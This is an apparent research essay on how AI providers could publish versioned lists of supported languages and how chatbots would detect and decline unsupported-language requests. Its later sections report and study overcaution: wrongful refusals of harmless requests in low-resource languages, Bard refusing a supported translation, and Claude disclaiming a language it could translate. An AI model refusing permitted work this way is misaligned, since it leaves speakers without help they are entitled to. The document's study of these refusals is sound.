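| Under review | Asturian, following instructions: 83 of 100 correct, down from 91 |
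| Reason | Same test, worse answers |
| Test version | Asturian instructions, version 1, unchanged |
| Threshold | Wilson lower bound of at least 80%, unchanged |
| Notice | Version 3.1 stays available for six months |
| Earlier lists | Lists for 3.0 and 3.1, at permanent addresses |

The reason for a change to the list matters because the list can change when the model doesn't. A later version of OpenAI's *Speech to text* leaves out the 57 languages and the 50% rule. It says Whisper, the same speech model, supports 98 languages with varying accuracy. Someone who compared the two pages might think the model had gained 41 languages, when OpenAI had only changed how it described the model's language support. Without an archived copy of the earlier page, a deployer couldn't tell which languages had passed the old threshold.

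A new test causes similar confusion. If the provider corrects bad questions or switches to another written standard, it should also run the old model on the new test, so that any difference in scores comes from the models rather than the test.

Announcing a removal in advance gives deployers time to find an alternative. In the same guide, OpenAI gives developers this kind of notice for several older speech models, which will shut down on 26 February 2027. Notice that a language will be removed is useful only if the old version stays available until then. A serious safety failure would justify removing the language immediately.

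Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, already publishes much of this information for its translation models, including their versions, their quality scores, and whether each has reached Firefox or is still in the test editions, Beta and Nightly. In *Machine Translation and data at Mozilla*, Pavlov (2025) reports 43 languages in production, with scores 1–5% away from Google Translate's on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Mozilla has an easier job than a chatbot provider because it trains small models for particular language pairs and can update one without affecting the rest.

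The evidence in a record can also be set to expire. ReqLLM does this for technical features, such as whether a model can send its reply piece by piece. Each entry has a tier, a reason and the date of the last check. Evidence stops counting 90 days after the last check, and an entry with no other evidence drops to "experimental". Most of the checks in the July 2026 file date from 29 or 30 May, so they would expire by the end of August unless someone reran them.

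For a support list, expiry makes most sense when the provider can change the model behind a name, as with the translation services. A downloaded model stays the same, so it won't be worse at Somali after 90 days. Full checks by speakers would also be too expensive to repeat every 90 days. At the earlier estimate of $500,000 for 200 languages, four rounds a year would cost $2 million. A provider could instead run a cheap automatic test every 90 days and pay speakers to investigate only when a score drops.

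## How a model would detect and decline an unsupported request

With a floor of 80%, Example Model 3.1 can follow instructions in Asturian but should not write letters in it. This limit affects users only if some software detects requests for Asturian letters and stops the model from writing them. Mukherjee and colleagues want the model to decline such requests but do not explain how it would detect them, which is the harder part.

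### One request, step by step

Suppose a resident opens the town council's chatbot, which runs on Example Model 3.1, and asks in Spanish for a letter in Asturian. The software would:

1. identify the language of the message, which is Spanish;
2. identify the language the user wants back, which is Asturian;
3. identify the task, which is writing a letter;
4. look up Asturian letters in the support list for version 3.1 and find them unsupported;
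5. decline, and offer to write the letter in Spanish or pass the request to someone on the staff who writes Asturian.

Language identification software can do only step 1. GlotLID would correctly label the message Spanish, and a rule that relied on GlotLID alone would let the request through. Steps 2 and 3 depend on what the message means, so a language model has to read it. A small, inexpensive model could do this by picking from the languages and tasks on the list. If the message doesn't name an output language, the software can default to the language the user wrote in.

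Other requests to the same chatbot would turn out differently:

| Message | Ability needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint in Asturian, to summarise in Spanish | Reading Asturian | Answer |
| A request in Asturian for a letter in Asturian | Reading and writing Asturian | Decline, and offer a letter in Spanish |
| A request in Spanish for a poem in Asturian | A kind of writing that nobody has tested | Depends on the provider's rule for untested tasks |
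| "Hola" | Unclear, since it could be Spanish or Asturian | Reply, and check again after a longer message |

The finished reply needs a check too, because a model can answer in the wrong language. Mukherjee and colleagues cite scores of 96–98% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a test of whether models reply in the right language. They calculate that a service handling two billion queries a day would reply in the wrong language more than 40 million times daily. That assumes the error rate is the same for everyday queries as for the test prompts, which is doubtful because so many everyday queries are in English. Running GlotLID on each reply would catch some of these mistakes, but the user would have to wait for the model to finish writing.

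A model that writes Asturian badly shouldn't write its own apology in Asturian. The provider could instead pay a translator to write a fixed message of two or three sentences, which is affordable even for 200 languages. The message should offer a choice of fallback languages, because the software can't reliably infer which one the user reads. Most Asturian speakers read Spanish, but a Kurdish speaker might read Turkish, Arabic, Persian or German. If the software can't identify the user's language, it can use the phone's or browser's language setting.

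### Where the rule can sit

The provider or deployer could put the rule in several places.

| Place | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Little computing, some engineering | Doesn't recognise the task or the requested output language |
| System prompt | Extra tokens in every request | The model may misidentify the language or ignore the rule |
| Training | A training run for each change to the list | The model may also decline in supported languages |
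| Deployer's product | Work for every deployer | Small deployers may not do it |

A classifier takes the least compute to run. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) reports that many language identification tools use fastText, a program for classifying large amounts of text that comes with a ready-made model for 176 languages. The provider can also add a supported language to the list without changing the language model.

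Listing the supported languages in the system prompt needs no extra software. If each entry took three tokens, a list as long as Muse Glimmer's 137 varieties would add about 400 tokens to each request. Providers often charge less for text that repeats between requests, so cost may matter less than reliability. The model would have to identify the language itself, and GPT-5 was much worse than GlotLID at identifying African languages.

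Training builds the behaviour into the model, so people who download the weights get it too. But the support list will change more often than the model. If new tests showed that the model wrote good enough letters in Asturian, the provider would have to retrain it before it stopped declining requests for them.

The deployer knows what the product is for, so if the council's chatbot only sorts complaints, nobody has to identify the task. The deployer can also let users choose a language from a menu, which removes much of the guesswork, and only the deployer can put users in touch with the council's staff.

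With an open-weight model, the deployer does most of this work. The provider can't make anyone run a classifier beside a downloaded model, and whoever runs the model writes the system prompt. Further training can also stop the model from declining, sometimes for good reason, as when a university improves the model's Asturian and wants it to write letters. The provider can publish a machine-readable support list, a recommended classifier and the fixed messages, so that deployers don't have to create their own.

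A combination of methods makes most sense for a model that the provider runs itself. A classifier can check the language of the message, a small language model can identify the task and the output language, and the deployer can supply the fallback.

### Where detection breaks

Short messages contain too little text for the software to identify the language. "Ja" is a word in more than ten languages, as *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026) points out, so the software needs the user's profile or the earlier conversation to tell which one it is. Names and borrowed words also make the language harder to identify. A French sentence about Apple is still French, and "Download" is an ordinary word in German.

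Many people also mix languages within a sentence, but most identification tools give each text a single label. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* describes a method that can recognise any combination of languages without extra training. The provider would still need a rule for responding to mixed messages. If a message is half Spanish and half Asturian, the model should probably answer if it can read both, and reply in the one it writes better.

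Checking the script is simpler than checking the language, and *Are you speaking my languages?* suggests it can be more practical. It works well for Armenian, Georgian and Greek, which have their own alphabets. But 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages use the Latin alphabet, so a script check can't distinguish most of them. It would also let through messages in Hindi typed in Latin letters without recognising them as Hindi. A language identification tool trained mainly on Hindi in Devanagari might label the same messages as another language and cause the model to decline them wrongly.

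*DIVERS-Bench* (2025), a comparison of language identification tools, shows how much a distinctive script helps. Seven of its eight tools scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on Lao, which has little digital text. On Latvian, which has more, GlotLID scored zero while three other tools scored between 0.82 and 0.93. GlotLID is very unlikely to have missed an official EU language every time, so the cause is probably a mismatch of codes like the one suspected for Albanian, with "lav" in the test and "lvs" in recent versions of GlotLID. A provider that made the same mistake would turn away every Latvian speaker, even if the model and the identification tool both worked correctly.

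Closely related languages are hard to tell apart even when the codes match. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) worked on three difficult groups: Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian; the Scandinavian languages; and the Romance varieties of northern Italy and southern France. They gave their tool more training text, merged some varieties it often confused, and added a label for noise. The noise label would be useful in a chatbot, where people paste in computer code, web addresses and rows of emoji that a tool might otherwise label as some small language.

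Fedorova and colleagues also tried combining several tools. This made the labels more precise but left far more text in low-resource languages unlabelled. Unlabelled text is already common with GlotLID alone. If the chatbot declined whenever the tool was unsure, it would turn away many speakers of small languages that the model does support. Asking users which language they are writing in would be better.

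A tool built for one group of languages can be very accurate. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) describes a classifier for the six varieties of Romansh, a language with about 40,000 speakers in Switzerland. The classifier averaged 97% accuracy on text like its training data. General tools often lose accuracy on different kinds of text, as GlotLID did on messy web text. A provider should therefore test its tool on real chat messages, including short and misspelled ones.

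### Why a good detector can still be wrong half the time

Even an accurate detector will make many wrong declines if few requests are in unsupported languages. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests and 1% of them, or 10,000, are in unsupported languages. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- correct declines: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000;
- wrong declines: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900.

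More than half of the people who see the message "I don't support your language well enough" would be writing in a language that the model supports. Another 1,000 people would get an answer when the model should have declined.

In general, if u is the share of requests in unsupported languages, c the share of these that the detector catches, and f the share of supported requests that it wrongly flags, then:

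share of declines that are correct = uc / [uc + (1 − u)f]

The table keeps c at 90% and changes the other two.

| Unsupported requests (u) | Wrongly flagged (f) | Correct declines per million | Wrong declines per million | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 5% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The same detector could therefore work well in a service where many people write in unsupported languages and badly in one where hardly anyone does. Reducing wrong flags usually helps more than catching the last few unsupported requests. If the detector caught all 10,000 unsupported requests instead of 9,000, the share of declines that were correct would rise only from 48% to 50%.

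The errors will also be spread unevenly, with few in English and many in supported languages that resemble unsupported ones. If all 9,900 wrong declines were in one language with 20,000 requests, about half of those requests would be declined, even though the overall error rate would still be 1%. Providers should measure wrong declines separately for each language.

Checking every message increases a user's risk of a wrong decline. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, a user who sends 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one. The software could wait for evidence from several messages, or decline only when two tools agree. If the tools made independent mistakes, requiring agreement would cut the wrong declines from 9,900 to 99 and the correct ones from 9,000 to 8,100. In practice, both tools would make mistakes on the same short and mixed-language messages, so the reduction in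 wrong declines would be smaller.

### Google's Bard in 2023

Google has already run a chatbot that declined requests in unsupported languages. It launched Bard, since renamed Gemini, in English in March 2023. *An LLM doesn't know its own mind about using multiple languages* (2023), a blog post from that April, reports that when asked which languages it spoke, Bard listed English, French, Spanish, German, Italian and Arabic, among others. It then declined a question in Spanish and referred the author to the Bard Help Center, but couldn't say where that was. The author found the page with a Google search. ChatGPT gave a reasonable answer to the Spanish question and correctly answered another in Arabic.

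In *What's ahead for Bard*, Hsiao (2023), the Google vice president in charge of Bard, announced on 10 May that Bard now also worked in Japanese and Korean and would soon support 40 languages. Hsiao wrote that Google would keep to high standards for quality and local nuance as it expanded. Tulsee Doshi, another Google manager, told the news agency EFE that the company had started with languages that it felt were ready and that had attracted interest (Al Navío, *google lanzara su chatbot de inteligencia artificial en espanol*). Google seems to have had some test of readiness, but neither statement gives a score or a threshold.

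Bard itself claimed to support far more languages. It told Slator, which covers the translation industry, that it could translate 133 (*Google Bard on Machine Translation*). When asked to work in an unsupported language, it declined, saying it was "trained to respond in a subset of languages at this time". Slator also tried all six directions between English, Japanese and Korean. Five worked, but Bard declined to translate from Japanese into English, replying in Japanese that it was still learning and couldn't answer the question. Both languages were on the list, so a simple lookup can't explain the refusal. Nothing in the reply indicated that Bard should have handled the request.

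I can find no count of how often Bard declined for this reason.

 

*Can LLMs be Good Financial Advisors?* (July 2023) put 13 banking questions to Bard and ChatGPT in English, African American Vernacular English and Telugu. A later review, *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making*, reports that Bard struggled with Telugu, while ChatGPT understood it but made grammatical errors. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries* (2023), ChatGPT sometimes refused requests for lack of language support, and in one experiment the people labelling its answers disagreed most often about these refusals.

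*Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) announced on 13 July that Bard now worked in over 40 languages. Users could have replies read aloud in over 40 languages, but some features supported fewer. For example, users could ask about images only in English. Bard also described itself more accurately. In Slator's *Google Bard Translation*, it correctly said that it could translate between 40 languages and listed them. For a language outside the list, it now offered to "try my best" instead of declining. That was only one reply, and Bard had been wrong about itself before, so it doesn't establish that Google had dropped the rule.

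The longer list also raised the problem of dialects. In its announcement for Arab users, *Meet Bard in Arabic* (2023), Google said that Bard understood questions in over 16 Arabic dialects. For *TARJAMAT* (2023), Kadaoui, Magdy and colleagues asked the updated Bard to translate into English 200 sentences each from Classical Arabic, Modern Standard Arabic and eight dialects. Native speakers sorted the replies that didn't follow the instruction. Most often, Bard had translated into the wrong language, usually Modern Standard Arabic, and it often introduced the result as an English translation. The next most common failure was giving no translation. Failures seemed more frequent in varieties with less public data, and the wrong-language error hardly occurred when the source was Modern Standard Arabic.

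Some of Bard's refusals may have had nothing to do with dialect. In one published example, Bard apologised and said it couldn't translate a line from a character who talks about killing someone and then turning himself in. Bard gave no reason, but a safety rule may have been responsible. In another, Bard refused a harmless sentence because it supposedly contained abusive language. The message should state whether a safety filter or a language limit caused the refusal, so the user knows whether to try rephrasing or switching languages.

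Bard's language support also depended on the model behind it. Google introduced its Gemini Pro model in December 2023 for English only and later extended it to over 40 languages, including Telugu, according to *Bard's latest updates*. Until then, Bard users in other languages were presumably still getting an older model under the same name. The Gemini app now works in 80 languages.

### Teaching models to abstain

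A model could estimate whether it is likely to get each question right, instead of looking up the language, and withhold answers that it estimates are wrong. Researchers call this abstaining. The model could then decline a hard question in a supported language and answer an easy one in an unsupported language.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, carried out the first study of abstention across many languages. They tested Aya-13B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that software had translated from English into 26 languages. Their method has three stages:

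1. The model answers the question.
2. The model comments on that answer in three languages related to the language of the question.
3. The model reads the comments and decides whether the answer is true. If it decides that the answer is false, it abstains.

They measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model answered correctly or held back a wrong answer. The table compares results on the exam questions for eight high-resource languages and seven low-resource ones.

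| Method | Aya-13B, high-resource | Aya-13B, low-resource | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is | 61.3% | 48.6% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Comments in English | 61.1% | 59.9% | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Comments in three related languages | 63.1% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Asking Aya for its confidence failed in low-resource languages because it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question. Comments in related languages worked best there. Feng and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9.2% over earlier methods. For GPT-4 on the exam questions, that maximum gain is a rise from about 62% to 68%.

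Even at 68%, the model makes the wrong decision on about one question in three. Abstain accuracy can also make a model that knows little look good. A model that answers only 40% of questions correctly would score 60% by abstaining every time. The method also takes five calls to the model per question instead of one. The seven low-resource languages were Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada, which all have many millions of speakers, so the results may not carry over to Asturian or Fon.

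These models are now old, but later work has kept much of the design. *CausalAbstain* (2025) used the same two main sets of questions and the same definition of a correct decision, with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4. Multiple-choice questions suit this research because software can check the answers, but they reveal little about whether a model would recognise that a letter it wrote in Asturian is too poor to send.

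*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested newer models on maths problems in English, French and Greek, some of which had no solution. With an ordinary prompt, most models rarely abstained, and only two Qwen3 models did so on about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. Telling the models they could abstain made all of them do so much more often. But the models built to be multilingual also rejected more solvable problems in French than in English, and more still in Greek.

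By contrast, the model adapted to French abstained most in French, and the one adapted to Greek abstained most in Greek, on both solvable and unsolvable problems. Extra training in a language apparently made the models more likely to decline in that language, even when they should have answered. Before releasing a model trained to decline requests, a provider should therefore test it in every supported language on requests it should accept.

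## When to answer, warn or decline

Even a model that could calculate exactly how likely it was to be right would need a rule for when that chance is high enough to answer. Mukherjee and colleagues offer no such rule. They write "We do have a concrete answer" about how to balance harm against usefulness, but they don't give one, so they almost certainly meant "do not have".

### Mistakes that nobody involved can see

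Suppose an asylum seeker who speaks Dari but no English uses software to translate a statement for a US court. Neither the asylum seeker nor the judge knows both languages, so neither can check the translation against the original. Garbled English would at least alert the judge to a problem, but a mistake in fluent English would go unnoticed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that even fluent translations in low-resource languages can contain errors that non-speakers can't detect.

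Such errors seem to have led to asylum denials. A translator told PBS, the US public broadcaster, that a machine translation from Dari had changed "I" to "we" in an asylum application. The application then no longer matched the applicant's first interview, and the judge rejected the case. The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* records a denial allegedly caused by the same error. It gives the language as Pashto, but the two may be accounts of one case. One pronoun can matter this much because the US government often denies applications over minor technicalities, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*. One of the group's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on (Taipei Times, 2023).

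A support list wouldn't prevent all of these mistakes. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a woman who said that "mi jefe" had abused her. In colloquial Spanish the phrase commonly means "my father", but the software translated it as "my boss", and she was at first refused asylum. She won her case after human translators stepped in. Spanish is one of the seven languages with the most data, so it would be on any provider's list.

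Similar cases have occurred in police work. The Professional Interpreter's blog post *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) mentions a man arrested because software translated an innocent greeting as a threat. In another case, a court excluded evidence because a machine had failed to convey a police officer's question.

Most of these accounts come from professional translators and interpreters, who have an interest in the outcome. The asylum cases date from 2023 or earlier, so they mostly involve translation apps rather than current chatbots. They show that one wrong word can do serious harm, but not how often this happens or how often human interpreters make similar mistakes.

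The evidence on medicine is more systematic. For *HealMed* (2026), 23 physicians and other medical experts helped build a test in nine languages. Ten models answered open-ended questions, and another language model scored the answers. About 47% of the Swahili answers and 60% of the Zulu answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 10% in English. Half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms.

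Eight of the ten models were open, however, and the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu and 4.31 in the six better-resourced languages. A language model assigned the scores, which may make them less reliable in Zulu, but they suggest that declining medical questions in Zulu would protect users of some models and needlessly deny answers to users of others.

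### What a decline takes away

Declining a request helps only if the user has a better option. Austin (2026) reports in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. According to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, US immigration courts can't find adequate interpreters for some languages, so people spend longer in detention. Asylum seekers must also complete their applications in English, and judges have ordered some who couldn't do so returned to the countries they fled. For someone in that position, a risky translation may be better than none.

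Models can also be more capable than their lists or their own answers suggest. Claude, for example, disclaimed any ability in Acehnese and then translated it well. Nor do high stakes alone justify declining a request. The Irish Times columnist Newton Emerson argued in December 2026 that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. That is too optimistic, because a doctor and patient can repeat a question when an answer makes no sense, whereas a judge reading a translated statement may never learn that it contains an error.

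Declining can also make the underlying problem worse. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, warn that wrongful refusals push people to switch languages, which reduces the data available in their own. Refusals can also drive people to less regulated tools. Declining requests because of their language could have both effects. If Asturian speakers learn that the council's chatbot works properly only in Spanish, they will write to it in Spanish, and the provider will see little demand for Asturian.

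### Do speakers already meet wrongful refusals?

Lucas and colleagues argue that speakers of low-resource languages face a "Dual Curse", in which models produce more harmful content in their languages and refuse more legitimate requests. In their main example, a Javanese-speaking student asks about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66, and the model declines, although it would answer the same question in English.

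Lucas and colleagues attribute this example to *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), but that experiment couldn't have shown it, because Shen's team gave GPT-4 only malicious requests, which it should have refused. Lucas and colleagues also cite a 20-point drop in how well GPT-4 followed instructions in low-resource languages. In Shen's table, the drop is closer to 25 points, and it measures replies that were nonsensical or missed the instruction, not refusals. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that some of their main figures rest largely on this one paper and need replication.

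Newer studies have measured refusals of harmless requests directly. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models in 60 languages, using harmless requests worded like harmful ones. *HealMed* also counted refusals by four commercial models.

| Study | Harmless requests | Share refused |
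|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 125 in each language | 4–9% overall, and 61.6% for one Mistral model in Punjabi |
| *HealMed* | 400 medical questions in each language | GPT-4o: 2.0% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili, none in English; GPT-5.4: none in these three |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Worded like harmful requests | Average of 3.2% to 31.8%, depending on the model |

Wrongful refusals happen, but the rate depends greatly on the model and the type of request. The Punjabi figure comes from a small, old model, and the newer GPT-5.4 didn't repeat GPT-4o's refusals in Swahili and Zulu. Neuwinger and colleagues may overstate the problem, because their human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a request was harmless. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also found that models often still answer harmless requests in lower-resource languages.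 Safeguards against harmful requests are weaker in some languages, but that is a separate problem.

Counting refusals can miss answers that safety training has made less helpful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with versions stripped of their refusal mechanism. They used harmless requests that sounded dangerous, in English and five other languages, and asked another model which reply was more helpful. For most of the models, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English, but the reverse was true for Qwen3. On two of the three tests, refusals explained little of this difference, because the safety-trained models had answered, but often with less practical detail.

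An answer that leaves out useful information without saying so can be worse than declining to answer, because the user doesn't know to look elsewhere. The study covered Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, so it provides little evidence about languages with the least data.

A provider that starts declining requests by language should count those declines separately from safety refusals, because the two problems need different fixes. The provider needs to improve the model's Zulu if it can't write the language, but needs to improve its safety training if it mistakes a harmless Zulu question for a dangerous one.

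### Working out how sure the model should be

The decision can be written as a comparison between answering and declining. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, B the benefit of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one, and F the value of the fallback. Answering is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, and declining is worth F. The model should therefore answer only if:

p > (H + F) / (B + H)

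With B = 1, H = 3 and F = 0.2, the bar is 3.2/4, or 80%. If a warning leads users to check the answer and this reduces H to 1, the bar falls to 1.2/2, or 60%.

The values below are illustrative, but they show how much the bar depends on the task and the fallback.

| Task | B | H | F | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a friend's message | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 17% |
| Drafting a letter that a speaker will correct | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 31% |
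| Translating a tenancy agreement | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Explaining a medicine leaflet, with a pharmacist nearby | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Translating an asylum form, with an interpreter available | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 98% |
| Translating an asylum form, with no interpreter and a deadline | 1 | 10 | −5 | 45% |

The last two rows involve the same form and the same harm from a mistake. In the last row, F is negative because missing the deadline would leave the applicant worse off. A model that is right 70% of the time should decline if an interpreter is available and answer if not. Providers can't know in advance which users will have an interpreter, which is a good reason to let deployers adjust the rule.

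A provider should also require the same accuracy in every language if the stakes and fallback are the same. On *HealMed*'s multiple-choice and logic questions, the five commercial models averaged 79–84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. They scored at most 5.5 points higher in the six better-resourced languages, so none averaged above 89.5% there. A provider that required 95% for medical questions would have to decline many of them in those languages too. Enforcing that requirement only in Zulu would deny Zulu speakers answers because of a standard that the model also misses in other languages.

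### When the calculation misleads

The biggest problem is that p, the chance that an answer is right, is usually unknown. Many languages have no good test for the task, and an average score can hide large differences between requests. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on short messages and 55% on long documents, and users send equal numbers of each. Its average is 75%, so a rule that requires an average of 80% would make it decline everything, when it should decline only the long documents.

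Better tests would help. In 2025, 12 linguists worked on an evaluation of language models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*. But even a good test can't show how much harm a mistake would do in a given request, because "Take one before bed" could be a line from a story or the instructions for a patient's medicine.

The formula also treats every answer as either right or wrong and counts only what happens to one user. A translation can be mostly right and still get the dose wrong. If thousands of people ask the same question, the same mistake can reach all of them.

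Warnings work only if people act on them. In the example above, a warning reduced H from 3 to 1. If only half of users heed it, the average harm is 2 and the bar is 73%. A model that is right 65% of the time should then decline, though it should answer if everyone heeds the warning. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test how users respond to such warnings, so a provider would need to find out before relying on them.

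Some users can't act on a warning, such as a Dari speaker who knows no English and so can't check an English translation. The warning may also never reach the person who relies on the text. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a UK immigration case in which the tribunal had to consider a witness letter translated by ChatGPT. A warning on the applicant's screen would help the tribunal only if it also appeared in the translation.

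### Refuse, warn or let the user decide

The provider has four main options, which it can combine.

| Response | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | The model failed every task tested in the language | Takes away any untested task the model can do |
| Task-specific refusal | The model does some tasks well and others badly | Needs a test for each task and software that recognises the task |
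| Answer with a warning | The stakes are low, or the user can check the answer | People may ignore the warning or lose it when they copy the text |
| User override | The user can judge and correct the output | Users who can't judge the output may override too |

Full refusal is rarely the best choice, and task-specific refusal should be the default where the provider has the evidence for it.

An override makes sense for Example Model 3.1's Asturian letters. Only 41 of 100 were good enough to send, but an Asturian speaker might still want a rough draft. With B = 1 and F = 0.2, answering is worthwhile at p = 0.41 if H is below (0.41 − 0.2)/0.59, or about 0.36. H could be that low for a speaker who only has to correct some verbs, but not for an official who can't read Asturian and plans to send the letter to a thousand residents.

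The model could therefore decline at first and offer a draft marked "needs correction by an Asturian speaker". This would also let people whom the detector had wrongly flagged continue in their own language. A hospital or court should be able to turn this option off if the person relying on the output can't check it and a human interpreter is available.

### Who should set the bar

The values of B, H and F depend partly on judgement, and a provider in California may judge them differently from the people who speak the language. Lucas and colleagues want communities to help define which requests are legitimate, and propose measuring wrongful refusals against those definitions. They also want communities to be able to refuse to take part. They take as their example Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data. A community could, for example, allow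 researchers to use its data but prohibit commercial products.

Language communities could also decide whether a model should decline requests in their language. One community might accept clumsy writing because it has no other tool, while another might not want a company's model to publish bad text in its language. But speakers of a language often disagree, and many languages have no institution that could represent them. A community's decision could set the default, and individuals could override it for private tasks, since it would be hard to justify stopping someone from using a poor translation to understand a letter from their doctor.

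### Why providers may list too few languages or too many

A provider has reasons to publish a short list of supported languages. Listing a language creates an expectation of quality, while leaving it out can shift responsibility to the deployer, as Meta's Llama 4 card does. The provider need not lose users of unlisted languages, as Peppin and colleagues observed with Mistral. As long as the model keeps answering in those languages, the provider can benefit from their use without promising those users anything.

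A long list of supported languages helps sell the model, especially if buyers compare totals and nobody asks for evidence. If the model declined requests in unlisted languages, a provider that left out a language would lose the people who use it. The provider would then have a reason to test and improve the model in that language, but also a reason to list the language without testing it.

The cost of testing could determine whether a provider supports a small language. The earlier estimate of $500,000 for 200 languages is $2,500 per language for each model version. If a language brings in less than that, dropping it is cheaper, however well the model works in it. A provider that is the only one to decline requests may also lose users to a rival that answers everything, as when Bard's early refusals led at least one user to go to ChatGPT.

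Providers should treat "not tested" differently from "tested and failed". If the model failed the test for a task in some language, it should decline that task in that language and offer a fallback. In an untested language, it should usually answer with a clear warning when the stakes are low, and direct the user to a human for high-stakes requests if one is available. This way, speakers of a small language wouldn't lose access to the model just because nobody had paid for a test.

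## Language disclosure in model documentation, law and voluntary commitments

Providers already publish several kinds of document that could list the languages a model supports, but no law or voluntary commitment covered here requires such a list. EU law comes closest, with one rule about the languages in a model's training data and another about the languages in which large online platforms moderate posts.

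### Data statements, model cards and tags

In 2018, before chatbots became popular, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, short descriptions that accompany a collection of text. A data statement identifies the language variety with a standard tag, such as "en-US" for American English, and describes it in prose. It also describes the people who wrote and labelled the text. A data statement for an Aragonese test would show which written standard the test follows. But a data statement describes only the data, and a model trained on good Aragonese text may still write Aragonese badly.

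The model card template that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 covers most of what a list of supported languages needs, including the model's version, out-of-scope uses, and separate test results for different groups of people. A provider can separate results by language in the same way. Meta lists the languages Llama 4 supports in its model card.

However, companies often leave basic facts out of their documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. A provider could also leave a language field blank.

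System cards have more room for test results, but companies usually write them for a model's launch. A support list that changes after launch would need its own page.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, lets uploaders tag a model with language codes, and visitors can filter models by those tags. For many small developers, the tags are the closest thing they already use to a machine-readable list of supported languages. But the uploader chooses the tags, and a tag such as "cy" for Welsh could mean that the model was trained on Welsh, passed a test in it, or merely produces text that looks like it. Hugging Face could remove much of this ambiguity by offering separate tags for languages trained on, tested and supported.

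Uppadhyay and colleagues want a standard evaluation card, which would hold the evidence behind such tags. If the card and the support list used the same codes and version names, software could link each listed language to its results.

### What the Transparency Index rewards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Only one is specifically about language, and it concerns training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which explains Meta's scores, to earn that point a company must name every language that makes up at least 1% of its training text, give each one's share, and explain how it identified the languages.

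Of the 13 companies, only IBM certainly earned the point for languages, because it earned all five points for disclosing the properties of its data. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned two of the five, one for the amount of data and another that may have been for languages. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned only the point for the amount of data, and the other eight companies earned none.

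Even a full disclosure would omit most small languages. No more than 100 languages can each make up at least 1% of a dataset, so Meta could not have named all 200 of Llama 4's training languages under a 1% threshold. In practice it would have named far fewer, because English takes up so much of the text. Welsh, for example, would almost certainly be below 1%, even if the model handled it well.

Meta scored zero on this indicator, although the same report lists its 12 supported languages elsewhere. The score follows the indicator's rule, since a list of supported languages doesn't show which languages were in the training data. But no other indicator specifically gives points for publishing such a list.

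The Index also requires little detail about multilingual ability. One indicator covers the abilities a company worked on after the main stage of training, and its sample answer includes "Multilingual language proficiency on non-English languages" without naming the languages. Meta earned the point for publishing test results partly by reporting a single average of 92.3 on MGSM, the school mathematics test. An average can hide a very poor score in one language, as Muse Glimmer's Wolof result showed.

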